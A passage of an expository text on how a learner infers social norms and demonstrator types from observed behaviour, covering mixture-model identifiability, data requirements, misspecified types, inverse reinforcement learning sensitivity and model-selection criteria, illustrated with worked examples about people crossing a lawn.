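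Collecting data from more people doesn't make up for too few walks per person. *Mixtures of Experts Models* compares two simulated datasets, each with 500 yes-or-no results from the same two types, whose rates were 0.27 and 0.82. With five results from each of 100 people, the Bayesian samples clustered around the right rates. With two results from each of 250 people, the samples spread along a curve of answers that fit the data equally well, so only the prior could favour one answer over another.

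The newcomer's three walks per person are therefore just enough to tell compliant and selfish types apart. Adding a careless type raises the minimum to five. With three walks, a population that is half compliant and half selfish, with the usual rates, looks exactly like one in which 20% of people are careless and cross at a rate of 0.5, 40% cross at 0.05 and 40% at 0.95. Other choices of rates fit any careless share from zero to 36%. The earlier calculations with three types avoided this problem only because they fixed the crossing rates in advance.

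### Watching people in different situations

The newcomer could instead watch each person once on each of several lawns, or facing several norms. Each type may then behave differently in each situation, which adds unknowns but also gives the types more ways to differ. Allman and colleagues show that 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1 yes-or-no observations per person are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is three observations for two types, five for three or four, and seven for eight, compared with fifteen for eight types under the 2K − 1 rule.

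The proof splits the observations into three groups and treats each as a separate view of the person. Two views can't identify the types, for the same reason that two observers weren't enough to estimate error rates from agreement.

This lower requirement is enough for almost every possible population. The exceptions include populations in which two types behave identically. If the guarantee has to hold for every population whose types all differ in every situation, the requirement goes back up to 2K − 1, as *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) shows. Counting unknowns is also an unreliable way to work out how much data is needed. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three types and four yes-or-no questions whose 14 unknowns can't be recovered, even though the answers provide 15 numbers.

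Varying the length of the detour can replace repeated observation of each person. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) cites a result for people who each make one choice, when the variable that affects the choice takes q different values. The data can identify up to √(q + 2) − 1 types, so two types need seven different detour lengths and three types need fourteen. This helps when a camera can't recognise individuals, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the probability of crossing rises with the time saved along a particular S-shaped curve. Observing each person several times removes the need for that assumption.

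All these counts also assume a small, known number of types. If crossing rates could have any distribution across the population, m walks per person would reveal only the first m moments of that distribution, such as its average and variance, as *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) notes. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) proves that exact identifiability then fails almost everywhere in a broad class of models. But it also shows that the range of settings that fit the same data shrinks faster than any power of the number of observations per person, so the remaining ambiguity may not matter if the learner observes each person often enough.

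### More walks or more people?

Once the types are identifiable, the main question is their separation: how differently they behave in the situations that the newcomer observes. If compliant and selfish people cross at rates of 0.1 and 0.9 and are equally common, the best rule after three walks is to assign each person to the type that matches what they did most often. This misclassifies someone who went against their type on two or three walks, with probability

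3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The rule therefore misclassifies 2.8% of people. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, the same rule misclassifies 35%, and it takes about 90 walks per person to bring the error back to 2.8%. With rates of 0.49 and 0.51, it takes about 9,000 walks per person. When the rates are already close, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of walks needed.

Watching more people would improve the estimate of how common each type is, but it wouldn't lower these error rates, which are already calculated for a newcomer who knows both crossing rates exactly. The table compares two ways of observing 300 walks when half of the population is compliant. The error in the share is the typical error (one standard error) in the estimated share of compliant people, again assuming that the crossing rates are known.

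| Rates | Walks observed | People misclassified | Error in the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 100 people, 3 walks each | 2.8% | 5 points |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 10 people, 30 walks each | almost none | 16 points |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 100 people, 3 walks each | 35% | 15 points |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 people, 30 walks each | 14% | 20 points |

Observing more people also makes it easier to tell whether the norm exists. Suppose that without a norm everyone crosses at a rate of 0.6, and that with one, half of them cross at 0.4 instead. Observing about 47 people on three walks each would typically be enough to favour a real norm by 20 to 1, although the newcomer would still misjudge the type of about a third of them. That may be enough for a learner that only has to comply, but one that has to work out whom to imitate, or whom to trust as a guide to the next norm, needs more walks per person.

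In the earlier example, if the newcomer must also estimate the crossing rates, two walks per person can't show whether half of the population complies or 60% does. With three walks each and rates of 0.1 and 0.9, about 50 people are typically enough for the data to favour the right answer by 20 to 1. If the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, the population that two walks can't distinguish from an even split has 60% of people at 0.42 and 40% at 0.62. Telling these two populations apart equally well would take about 560,000 people with three walks each, or about thirty with 90 walks each.

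So many people are needed because only the third average differs between the two populations, and that difference shrinks with the cube of the gap between the rates. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, so halving the gap multiplies the number by about 64. Gordon and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number grows like 1/ζ raised to a power proportional to the number of types, where ζ is the smallest difference between any two types on any single observation.

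### Sequences of choices

An episode can be a single choice, such as whether to cross a lawn, or a long path with many choices. If each episode has a single type, every step provides evidence about that type, so the length of an episode matters in the same way as the number of walks per person.

The simplest model of such paths is a mixture of Markov chains, in which each type has its own probabilities of moving from one place to another. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives a method that provably assigns every episode to the right type if there are enough episodes and they are long enough. The method also handles Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the next place depends on both the current place and the chosen action.

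Kausik and colleagues' guarantee requires that every pair of types has a situation that both are in at least a share α of the time, and where what happens next differs between them by at least Δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the required number of episodes grows as 1/(α³Δ⁸) and their required length as 1/(α³Δ⁶). Halving Δ therefore multiplies the required number of episodes by 256 and their length by 64. Kausik and colleagues describe this dependence as conservative, so the figures suggest that similar types need much more data but may overstate how much.

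Their experiment used 1,000 simulated paths from two versions of an 8-by-8 grid, one of which tended to push the traveller towards worse squares. Their method labelled 96.6% of the paths correctly, compared with 73.2% for EM with random starts. Errors in the initial sorting fell sharply once paths were 60 to 70 steps long, nearly three times the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the traveller's position to stop depending on where it started. However, the two versions differed in how the grid responded to the traveller, not in what the traveller chose. A norm learner would need to apply the method to differences in people's choices.

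Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains*, worked out how well any method could do. The answer depends on the quantity

D = Σₛ (share of time spent in s) × (average log Bayes factor from one step out of s)

where s runs over the places and the Bayes factor compares the true type with its closest rival. For a walk on the lawn, the average log Bayes factor is 1.76 with rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and 0.08 with rates of 0.4 and 0.6. For episodes of H steps, the share of sorting errors can't fall much faster than exp(−2HD). Lee and colleagues' own method also achieves an exponential fall, though a slower one if travellers take a long time to move around.

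D adds up the evidence from every place, so it works better than a test based on one informative situation when the types differ slightly everywhere. If travellers visit S places about equally often, episode length must grow as S³ for the guarantee of Kausik and colleagues to hold, but only as S² for that of Lee and colleagues. The method of Lee and colleagues also did better in simulations and on listening histories from the music service Last.fm.

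Learning how each type behaves is a different task from sorting the episodes, and its accuracy can depend mainly on the total number of steps. In a simple case with m episodes of length T, *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) derives an error bound that shrinks as 1/(mT), while the bound from Kausik and colleagues' work shrinks as 1/(mT^(2/3)). Making episodes eight times longer divides the first bound by eight and the second by four. However, the newer bound applies only when there are more and longer episodes than the older one requires.

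### Carelessness or indifference?

When the types have reward functions, the data may also be insufficient to determine how careless someone is. In the earlier formula, β measures how closely a person's behaviour follows their interests. Doubling β and halving all of that person's rewards and penalties changes none of their choices. An inattentive person who cares a lot about saving a minute therefore looks just like an attentive person who hardly cares, and observing more walks or lawns won't help tell them apart.

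*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) resolves this by assuming that every type's rewards have the same overall size. It models K kinds of reward and H levels of randomness, and allows every combination of the two. The paper proves that episodes of 2KHS − 1 steps are long enough to identify everything except the labels, where S is again the number of places. That is 639 steps in its simulations, which have 80 squares, two kinds of reward and two levels of randomness.

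The simulations showed the same trade-off as the lawn. When episodes had only ten steps, adding more episodes improved the reward estimates but hardly helped to sort the episodes. Longer episodes improved both the estimates and the sorting. With 300 episodes of 1,000 steps, the method chose the right numbers of rewards and randomness levels in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the setting.

Real data can fall far short of such lengths. Zhu, Fang and Zheng also applied their model to 140 autumn migrations by white storks, on a map of 7,893 squares, and settled on four kinds of reward and three levels of randomness. Their theorem's guarantee would need about 189,000 steps per migration, but the storks' records averaged 74, so it doesn't cover these groups. The groups may still be right, because the theorem gives a sufficient length rather than a necessary one, and the birds' rewards depended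 on only five features.

The assumption of equal-sized rewards is also somewhat doubtful in a norm learner. Some people have more at stake in crossing the lawn, and the model would treat them as less careless than everyone else.

### Norms that seldom matter

Some norms seldom conflict with convenience, so most walks provide no evidence about them. Suppose people are allowed to cross the grass except when the gardener has just reseeded it, which affects one walk in fifty. If a camera records three walks by each of 1,000 people, only about 60 of the 3,000 walks will pass reseeded grass, and only about one person will pass it more than once. From people who have each faced the norm once, the newcomer can learn the average crossing rate but nothing else about the types.

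The newcomer has to watch an average of 150 of a person's walks to see three informative ones. Some people will happen to pass reseeded grass less often, so to be 95% sure of seeing a particular person pass it at least three times, the newcomer has to watch about 315 of their walks. If the types differ only as much as 0.4 and 0.6, classifying a person well would require 90 informative walks, or about 4,500 walks in all.

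In the theory of Markov chains, too, a place that travellers visit one-fiftieth as often contributes one-fiftieth as much to D. Kausik and colleagues' guarantee cubes the frequency of the situation that distinguishes the types, so the required number and length of episodes both rise by a factor of 125,000. The true increase should be much closer to fiftyfold, but either way the total number of recorded episodes is a poor guide to how much a learner can know about a rare norm.

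The other walks can also outweigh the informative ones. Suppose some people stop at a bench on 60% of walks and others on 40%, for reasons unrelated to the norm. Each ordinary walk contributes 0.08 to the average log Bayes factor for telling those two groups apart, so 49 of them contribute about 4. The single walk past reseeded grass contributes 1.76 to telling compliant people from selfish ones. A model with two types would therefore probably divide people by how often they stop at the bench rather than by whether they are compliant or selfish.

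A newcomer who knows when the grass has been reseeded can avoid most of this by watching only then, since three of those walks are about as informative as 150 chosen at random. But compliant people may plan around the norm and leave by another gate on those days. If half of them do, a population split evenly between the two types will look two-thirds selfish from the lawn.

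## What happens when the assumed types are wrong?

All these estimates of how much data a newcomer needs assume that the model is correct. A model is misspecified when none of its possible settings matches the process that produced the data. For example, it may have two types when the crowd has three, or treat people as independent when they copy each other. More data doesn't fix this. The model's estimates still tend to converge, but they can converge on a wrong answer, and the learner grows more certain of it.

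Wrong assumptions about the types can cause errors in classifying demonstrators, in learning the norm, or in both. For example, a newcomer may still learn to keep off the grass after misjudging who complies, or may learn the opposite norm despite sorting everyone into the right groups.

### Settling on the closest wrong answer

The general result comes from White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, who built on earlier work by Berk and Huber. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities f are from the true probabilities g:

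D(g, f) = Σₓ g(x) log(g(x) ÷ f(x))

The sum is over everything people might do. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. As the data grow, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the setting with the smallest divergence, provided that setting is unique and some technical conditions hold.

Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short derivation. With more and more observations, the average log-likelihood of a setting approaches

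Σₓ g(x) log f(x) = Σₓ g(x) log g(x) − D(g, f)

The first term on the right is the same for every setting, so the setting with the highest likelihood has the smallest divergence.

The divergence depends only on how well a setting predicts behaviour. If a setting with the wrong norm predicts behaviour slightly better than every setting with the right norm, the learner ends up sure of the wrong norm. With each observation, the log Bayes factor between two hypotheses grows on average by the difference between their divergences, so the odds grow exponentially even if both hypotheses are false.

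The lawn that people avoid only when it is wet, described near the start, is an example of this. There is no norm, and everyone crosses on two walks out of three. The learner expects a crossing rate of 0.4 with a norm and 0.9 without one. The divergence from the true rate is smaller with the norm (0.145) than without it (0.201), so the data from fifty people with three walks each favoured the nonexistent norm by nearly 5,000 to 1. Data from a hundred people would favour it by about 24 million to 1.

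The usual measures of uncertainty don't protect against wrongly assumed types, because they assume that the model is right. White showed that the standard statistical tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, and the usual formula for standard errors also fails.

### Ten walkers and a missing type

Suppose there is a norm against crossing the lawn, and ten people take ten walks each. Four compliant people cross once each, four selfish people cross nine times each, and two careless people cross five times each. The newcomer's model has only a compliant and a selfish type, so it has to account for the careless people using those two types.

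Start EM with equal shares and crossing rates of 0.2 for the compliant type and 0.9 for the selfish type. In the E-step, eight of the walkers are easy to classify. For a careless walker, with five crossings and five walks on the path, the comparison is

- compliant: (0.2 × 0.8)⁵ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻⁴
- selfish: (0.9 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶

The compliant type therefore gets a responsibility of 0.947 for each careless walker. The M-step then gives

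- compliant share: (4 + 2 × 0.947) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.589
- compliant crossing rate: (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.947 × 5) ÷ 58.9 ≈ 0.229
- selfish crossing rate: (50 − 13.5) ÷ 41.1 ≈ 0.890

Further passes barely change these numbers. The responsibility rises to 0.972 and the estimates level off at the values in the first column below. Starting from rates of 0.1 and 0.8 instead gives the values in the second column, which is a mirror image of the first and has the same likelihood.

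| | Start at 0.2 and 0.9 | Start at 0.1 and 0.8 | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant share | 59% | 41% | 40% |
| Compliant crossing rate | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Selfish share | 41% | 59% | 40% |
| Selfish crossing rate | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Careless people counted as | compliant | selfish | careless |

Two newcomers with the same data and the same model could therefore disagree about whether most people comply, and each would be about 97% sure how to classify the careless walkers. A third newcomer who started from the balanced rates of 0.1 and 0.9 would get stuck between the two answers and would estimate that half the people comply, with rates of 0.18 and 0.82. That solution has two thirds of the likelihood of either of the other two.

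The evidence for a norm remains strong despite these problems. If there were no norm and everyone shared a single crossing rate, the best-fitting rate would be 0.5, and either of the two best solutions fits better than that by about 25 million to 1. The inferred types are less reliable, which matters if the newcomer uses them. Someone who imitated the compliant type would cross the grass on 23% of walks under one solution and 11% under the other.

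The exact tie depends on both careless walkers crossing exactly five times. In a very large crowd with the same three types, people's counts would vary by chance, and EM would reach the same estimate from either starting point, with 50% of people compliant and crossing at a rate of 0.16. A two-type model can't get closer to the truth than this, but both numbers are still wrong. With 10,000 people, the standard error of the compliant share would be about half a percentage point, so the true share of 40% would seem to be ruled out by a wide margin.

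### Finding types that do not exist

Letting the learner choose the number of types would help the newcomer with the ten walkers. But it creates the opposite problem if the model's assumptions about how people within a type behave are wrong.

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied mixtures that put a prior on the number of types. The posterior concentrates on the true number if the assumed shape of each type's distribution is exactly right. But when that shape is even slightly wrong, under fairly mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number goes to zero as the data grow, so the learner keeps adding types.

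The learner adds types as the sample grows because it is getting the overall distribution right. A mixture of wrongly shaped types can approximate the true distribution more and more closely, but only by using more and more types. A few types suffice for a small sample because the remaining errors are too small to notice. As the sample grows, those errors become detectable, and the model can reduce them only by adding types.

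In one test, the data came from a single group whose measurements followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. A model made of bell curves inferred more groups as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000. The same thing happened when 99% of the data came from two perfect bell curves and only 1% from a Laplace distribution. On real data from mouse brain cells, the model found the accepted number of groups with 100 cells but exceeded it with larger samples, so a test on only 100 cells would have made the method appear to work.

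Setting a maximum doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then typically settles at the maximum. A Dirichlet process, which several of the reward-learning methods described earlier use to choose the number of types, doesn't solve it either. Cai and colleagues cite proofs that its usual form gets the number wrong even when the assumed shape of each type is right. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) proposed a finite mixture as an alternative, but warned that its estimate of the number would also be sensitive to the assumed shape.

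In the lawn example, the assumed shape is wrong if people of the same type differ in how often they cross. The earlier crowd had no types, and its crossing rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two types were enough to fit three walks per person perfectly, but a perfect fit takes six types with ten walks per person and 51 with 100. The theorem of Cai and colleagues doesn't apply directly here, because a fixed number of walks has only a limited number of outcomes. But similarly, given enough people, a newcomer who watches each of them for longer will find more types.

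Spurious types mainly cause the newcomer to sort people wrongly. Splitting compliant people into strict and relaxed groups, for example, needn't change the norm the newcomer infers. But the newcomer may miss the norm if they also allow any number of types under the hypothesis that there is no norm, because enough people with different tastes can explain any pattern of crossings.

### A group with its own norm

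At some colleges, fellows may walk on the grass and students may not. Suppose a newcomer doesn't know this and can't tell fellows from students. A fellow who crosses the grass on nine walks out of ten looks selfish by odds of about 43 million to 1, although the fellow is following the rules.

The newcomer still learns the right norm for students. If the newcomer is a fellow, they take the long way round for no reason, which is a small loss. They lose more when they use the same types to learn other norms. Suppose they want to learn whether people are expected to queue in the dining hall. A compliant person queues nine times in ten if that is the norm and one time in ten if it isn't, so seeing three compliant people queue would favour the norm by 729 to 1. If the three are fellows whom the model has already classified as selfish, their queuing provides almost no evidence for the norm.

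Qiao and colleagues give each type its own constraints, which would suit the college but not a lawn where some people ignore the norm. Walks across the lawn look the same in both cases, so the newcomer needs to know something else about the people, such as who is a fellow.

A model may also have no separate type for the minority and so merge it with everybody else. Researchers have studied this mistake most closely in preference learning, where people compare pairs of answers and a language model learns which answers people like. The standard method assumes that everyone shares one set of preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how badly this can go with two hidden types. Suppose that 70% of people like an option slightly, giving it a value of 1 compared with 0 for the alternative, and that 30% hate it and give it a value of −10. The probability of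 choosing it is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−value))

so the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second group almost never. Overall, people choose it 51% of the time, and the standard method concludes that its value is slightly positive. The true average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Making the minority hate the option ten times as much would change almost nothing, because they already reject it nearly every time.

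Aouad and colleagues also prove a more general version for one common kind of data. Each person's influence on the result is proportional to how variable their choices are, so the people who care most have the least influence. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes the same standard method as an accidental election, because it ranks options by Borda count even though nobody chose that voting rule. Borda count scores each option by how often it would beat the others and gives little weight to the strength of people's preferences.

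The error is usually smaller than in the two-type example. In a simulation based on real users' preferences, Aouad and colleagues found that the standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of comparisons. An average preference isn't a norm, but a type that merged students with fellows would have the same defect, because its crossing rate would describe neither group.

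### When people copy each other

The mixture likelihood multiplies the probabilities of different people's behaviour, which is valid only if they act independently given the norm and their types. Nearly a third of participants in the traffic-light experiments followed the rule only if enough others did, so this assumption is often false.

Suppose there is a norm and ten people walk past the lawn one after another, each copying the person in front. The newcomer expects half to be compliant and half selfish, with the usual rates. On Monday the first person takes the path, and so do the other nine. Each walk on the path multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, so the newcomer computes odds of nearly 10 million to 1 in favour. On Tuesday the first person is selfish and crosses the lawn, and everyone follows. Each crossing multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, so the newcomer computes odds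 of 357 to 1 against.

Only the first walker provided any information about the norm on either day, so the correct odds were 5 to 1 in favour on Monday and 1.8 to 1 against on Tuesday. Copying therefore turns weak evidence into near-certainty, in whichever direction the first person went. The same nine people also look mostly compliant on Monday and mostly selfish on Tuesday.

Watching for longer helps if people copy each other only loosely. According to Shalizi's review of a later book by White, estimates can still converge to the best approximation when observations are somewhat dependent. On the lawn, watching for longer might help if people are influenced only by the last few walkers and each morning's walkers are unaffected by the day before. It doesn't help if one early violation sets a habit that lasts for years, because the newcomer then effectively has a single observation.

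Even when the estimates converge, the best approximation may not be very useful. A person who complies only in good company has no fixed crossing rate, so the model assigns them an average that depends on the company they happened to keep while the newcomer was watching.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

Some people cross the grass because the path is flooded or because someone has collapsed on the other side. Most norms allow for such cases, but a newcomer who sees only the crossing will count it as a violation.

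Suppose a compliant person takes three walks. The path is flooded on two of them, so they cross, and on the third they take the path. If the newcomer treats all three walks alike, the odds come out at 9 to 1 that the person is selfish. But everyone has to cross when the path is flooded, so those two walks are no evidence of anyone's type. If the newcomer ignores them, the odds become 9 to 1 that the person is compliant.

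Here the newcomer has misjudged which options were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this error in robots that learn what people want. In its example, a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realize this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst one for their true goals among the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot shifts its beliefs towards the opposite goals. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, and the paper suggests designers could deliberately err in the safer direction.

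Steinhardt and Evans point out that inverse reinforcement learning can also go wrong when its model is mistaken about what people know or what they are planning. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed may look as if they wanted a walk. Someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100 may look as if they enjoy boring tasks. Assuming they enjoy the task predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time, so even a small flaw in the correct explanation could make that explanation fit worse than the wrong one.

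They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model assumes that Alice plans sensibly, apart from some random noise. A sensible planner would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days of delay this model assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about it. When Alice finally does the task, the model attributes her behavior to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns almost to where it started. A second model, which allows for people who give too much weight to the present, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

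Suppose Alice has a library book to return, and a newcomer who assumes the three usual types counts each day's delay as a violation. If she delays for eight days and returns the book on the ninth, the newcomer would still think she is about 22 times as likely to be selfish as careless, assuming those two types are equally common, and would almost rule out compliant. The newcomer would never recognize her as someone who accepts the norm but procrastinates.

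A learner who misreads exceptions can fail to identify the norm as well as the types. If the newcomer visits mainly on flooded days, they see almost everyone cross, and there seems to be no norm. Similarly, in the village where farmers often failed to catch the cleaner they were supposed to pay, the learners concluded that the farmers had no duty to pay.

### When most people are selfish

A learner needs some way to decide which group is compliant. It may assume that most people comply, but this method fails when most don't.

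Suppose there is a norm against crossing the grass, but seven people out of ten cross on all three of their walks and the other three never cross. The newcomer doesn't know which route is quicker and considers two norms, "keep off the grass" and "keep off the path". Whichever it is, they assume that 80% of people break it one time in ten and the rest break it nine times in ten. The probability of a walker's behaviour is then

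- always follows the supposed norm: 0.8 × 0.729 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.583
- always breaks it: 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.729 ≈ 0.147

Each walker therefore multiplies the odds by about 4 in favour of whichever norm they follow. Seven people follow "keep off the path" and three follow "keep off the grass", so the newcomer favours the wrong norm by about 4⁴, or 250 to 1. Watching more people from the same crowd would make the newcomer more confident in the wrong norm.

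The newcomer has sorted all ten people into the right groups but has mislabeled the groups and inferred the wrong norm. Both mistakes come from assuming the wrong share of compliant people. If the newcomer estimated that share from the walks instead, the two norms would fit equally well.

As before, knowing which route is quicker would prevent the mistake, because the learner could then rule out that the three who never cross are selfish or are obeying a norm to keep off the path. In general, a selfish majority is most dangerous when the learner doesn't understand what people gain by breaking the rule. A robot that watched drivers roll through stop signs might conclude that stopping there is forbidden if it didn't know that stopping takes time.

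### Which errors are harmless?

The examples so far show that particular mistakes can do harm, but for learners that infer rewards, researchers have also proved in general which mistakes are harmless. Such a learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's actions depend on what they want. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with β times its value, as in the formula for the three types on the lawn.

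A wrong value of β for a single demonstrator is harmless, because the learned reward still ranks all possible ways of behaving in the correct order. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The order stays correct because β trades off against the size of the rewards, as described earlier. A learner that assumes half the true β infers a reward twice as large.

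*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to rewards that a learner reuses in new surroundings. It treats a wrong noise level as the same kind of rescaling, within limits on the size of the reward, and also allows for an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal. The learned reward then works about as well as the expert, apart from the usual error from limited data.

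These results cover one demonstrator at a time. Rescaling one person's reward doesn't change their priorities, but it does change their weight in an average over people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices alone can't identify the average preference of a mixed population, even with unlimited data, if the learner doesn't know how much evidence people gather before choosing.

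Many other errors are harmless if the learner needs only to find the best behaviour, not to rank every alternative. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model still finds the best behaviour if, in every situation, people choose the best action more often than any other and every action has some chance of being chosen. A compliant walker who slips one time in ten meets both conditions, however irregular the slips. A selfish walker fails the first because their most common action is the violation. Pooling the walks of the original six walkers also breaks the first condition, because they crossed on 10 of 18.

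*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes this work as showing that a wrong behavioural model almost always leads to a wrong reward. That is fair if the reward has to rank every possible behaviour correctly, but too pessimistic if only the best behaviour matters. The summary does fit learners that assume people always act optimally, since Skalse and Abate found that this assumption tolerates no misspecification.

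Errors about how much people discount the future are much more dangerous. Most models assume that a reward one step later is worth only a fraction γ as much. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an error in γ, however small, can make the learned reward nearly unrelated to the true one. In their first paper, they had expected a nearly correct γ to give a nearly correct reward.

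The reason is that large rewards and penalties can cancel out at one discount rate and not at another. Suppose a reward function gives 90 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. If γ is 0.9, the later penalty is worth 90 on entry, so the room doesn't affect the person's behaviour and the learner can't rule these numbers out. If γ is really 0.95, the penalty is worth 95 and entering the room loses the person 5 points overall, which could outweigh everything they care about. With larger numbers, a smaller error in γ has the same effect. The same paper proves a similar result for mistakes about what people's actions lead to.

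Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Somebody who crosses the lawn on 51% of walks slightly prefers crossing, while somebody who crosses on 49% slightly prefers the path, so almost identical behaviour can come from opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann one, can guarantee a nearly correct reward from nearly correct behaviour.

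These are worst cases, and it is unclear how often they occur. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct tiny errors that ruin the inferred reward, but argue that such errors are contrived. Under an extra assumption, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence between true and assumed behaviour

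so improving the behavioural model steadily tightens the limit on the error. The assumption is that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere as the reward changes, by at least an amount c. In their experiments with small grids and a moon-landing game, small errors in the model led to only small errors in the reward, including with data from real players.

Skalse and Abate object that nobody knows how often the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere, as this result assumes. The assumption fails for mixtures like the ten-walker example, where the log-likelihood had two peaks, because a curve of that shape can have only one. The reassuring result therefore doesn't cover a learner that has to infer people's types.

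*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners given the correct model of a simulated person's bias with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Assuming the wrong model hurt inference far more than switching from one bias to another did. For example, one simulated person looked at most four steps ahead, so it went for a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner inferred that the distant reward couldn't be much better.

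A norm learner is partly protected from the worst of these results because it usually chooses from a short list of explicit norms. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted. If the only options are "keep off the grass" and "no norm", the learner can't infer large rewards that happen to cancel out. But the list has to include the right norm, which it doesn't if it leaves out the exception for floods.

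Learning the behavioural model from the same data is only a limited solution. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If a learner infers both what a person wants and how they act on it from a single stream of behaviour, and prefers the simplest combination, some degenerate explanations will always do as well as the right one. For example, someone who always crosses the lawn could be a selfish person ignoring one norm, a compliant person following the opposite norm, or a person who deliberately does whatever is forbidden. The newcomer can rule some of these out only by assuming something about how people respond to norms, and the three types are one such assumption.

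## How can a wrong set of types be caught or made less harmful?

A norm learner has to assume something about the types, but it can try several assumptions on the same data and compare the results. The number of types is the easiest assumption to vary. Analysts can't choose that number by likelihood alone, because adding a type never lowers the maximum likelihood. They therefore add a penalty, and the common criteria differ in what they penalise.

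### Choosing the number of types

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) penalises extra parameters:

BIC = −2 log L + ν log n

L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, ν is the number of parameters it estimates, and n is the number of observations. Lower BIC values are better. An extra parameter is worth including only if it multiplies the likelihood by more than √n. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert explain in *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) that BIC approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over all its possible parameter values, while ignoring the prior. A model can score well by describing behaviour well, whether or not its types overlap.

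The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) also rewards clear sorting. It uses the entropy of the responsibilities:

E = −Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ log rᵢₖ

ICL = BIC + 2E

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of every demonstrator's type, and rises as the model becomes less certain. *Combining Mixture Components for Clustering* reports that the inventors of ICL argued that finding the best groups is a different goal from finding the best-fitting mixture.

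The normalized entropy criterion (NEC), which grew out of *An Entropy criterion for assessing the number of clusters*, divides the entropy by the improvement over a single type:

NEC = E ÷ (log L for K types − log L for one type)

The normalized entropy criterion (NEC) favors models that gain a lot of fit for little ambiguity. With one type, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the original version couldn't compare one type with several. *An improvement of the NEC criterion for assessing the number of clusters* (Biernacki, Celeux and Govaert, 1999) extended it to cover that case.

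To see the criteria at work, double the earlier crowd of ten. Twenty people take ten walks each. Eight compliant people cross once, eight selfish people cross nine times, and four careless people cross five times. The best fits give:

| Types | Log-likelihood | Entropy | BIC | ICL | NEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −138.6 | 0 | 280.3 | 280.3 | undefined |
| 2 | −104.6 | 0.52 | 218.1 | 219.1 | 0.015 |
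| 3 | −100.5 | 1.65 | 216.0 | 219.3 | 0.043 |

BIC selects all three types. The third type adds two parameters, so it has to raise the likelihood 20-fold, and it does so 56-fold. NEC selects two types, and so, narrowly, does ICL, because a person who crosses once in ten walks could conceivably be careless. With the original ten people, even BIC would select two types, since the third raises the likelihood only 7.5-fold and needs to raise it tenfold.

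The result also depends on what counts as an observation. If n counted the 200 walks instead of the 20 people, the third type would need a 200-fold improvement and BIC would reject it. People seem the better unit here, because the model treats different people as independent, but not one person's walks. Published studies differ on which unit they count, as the two experiments below show.

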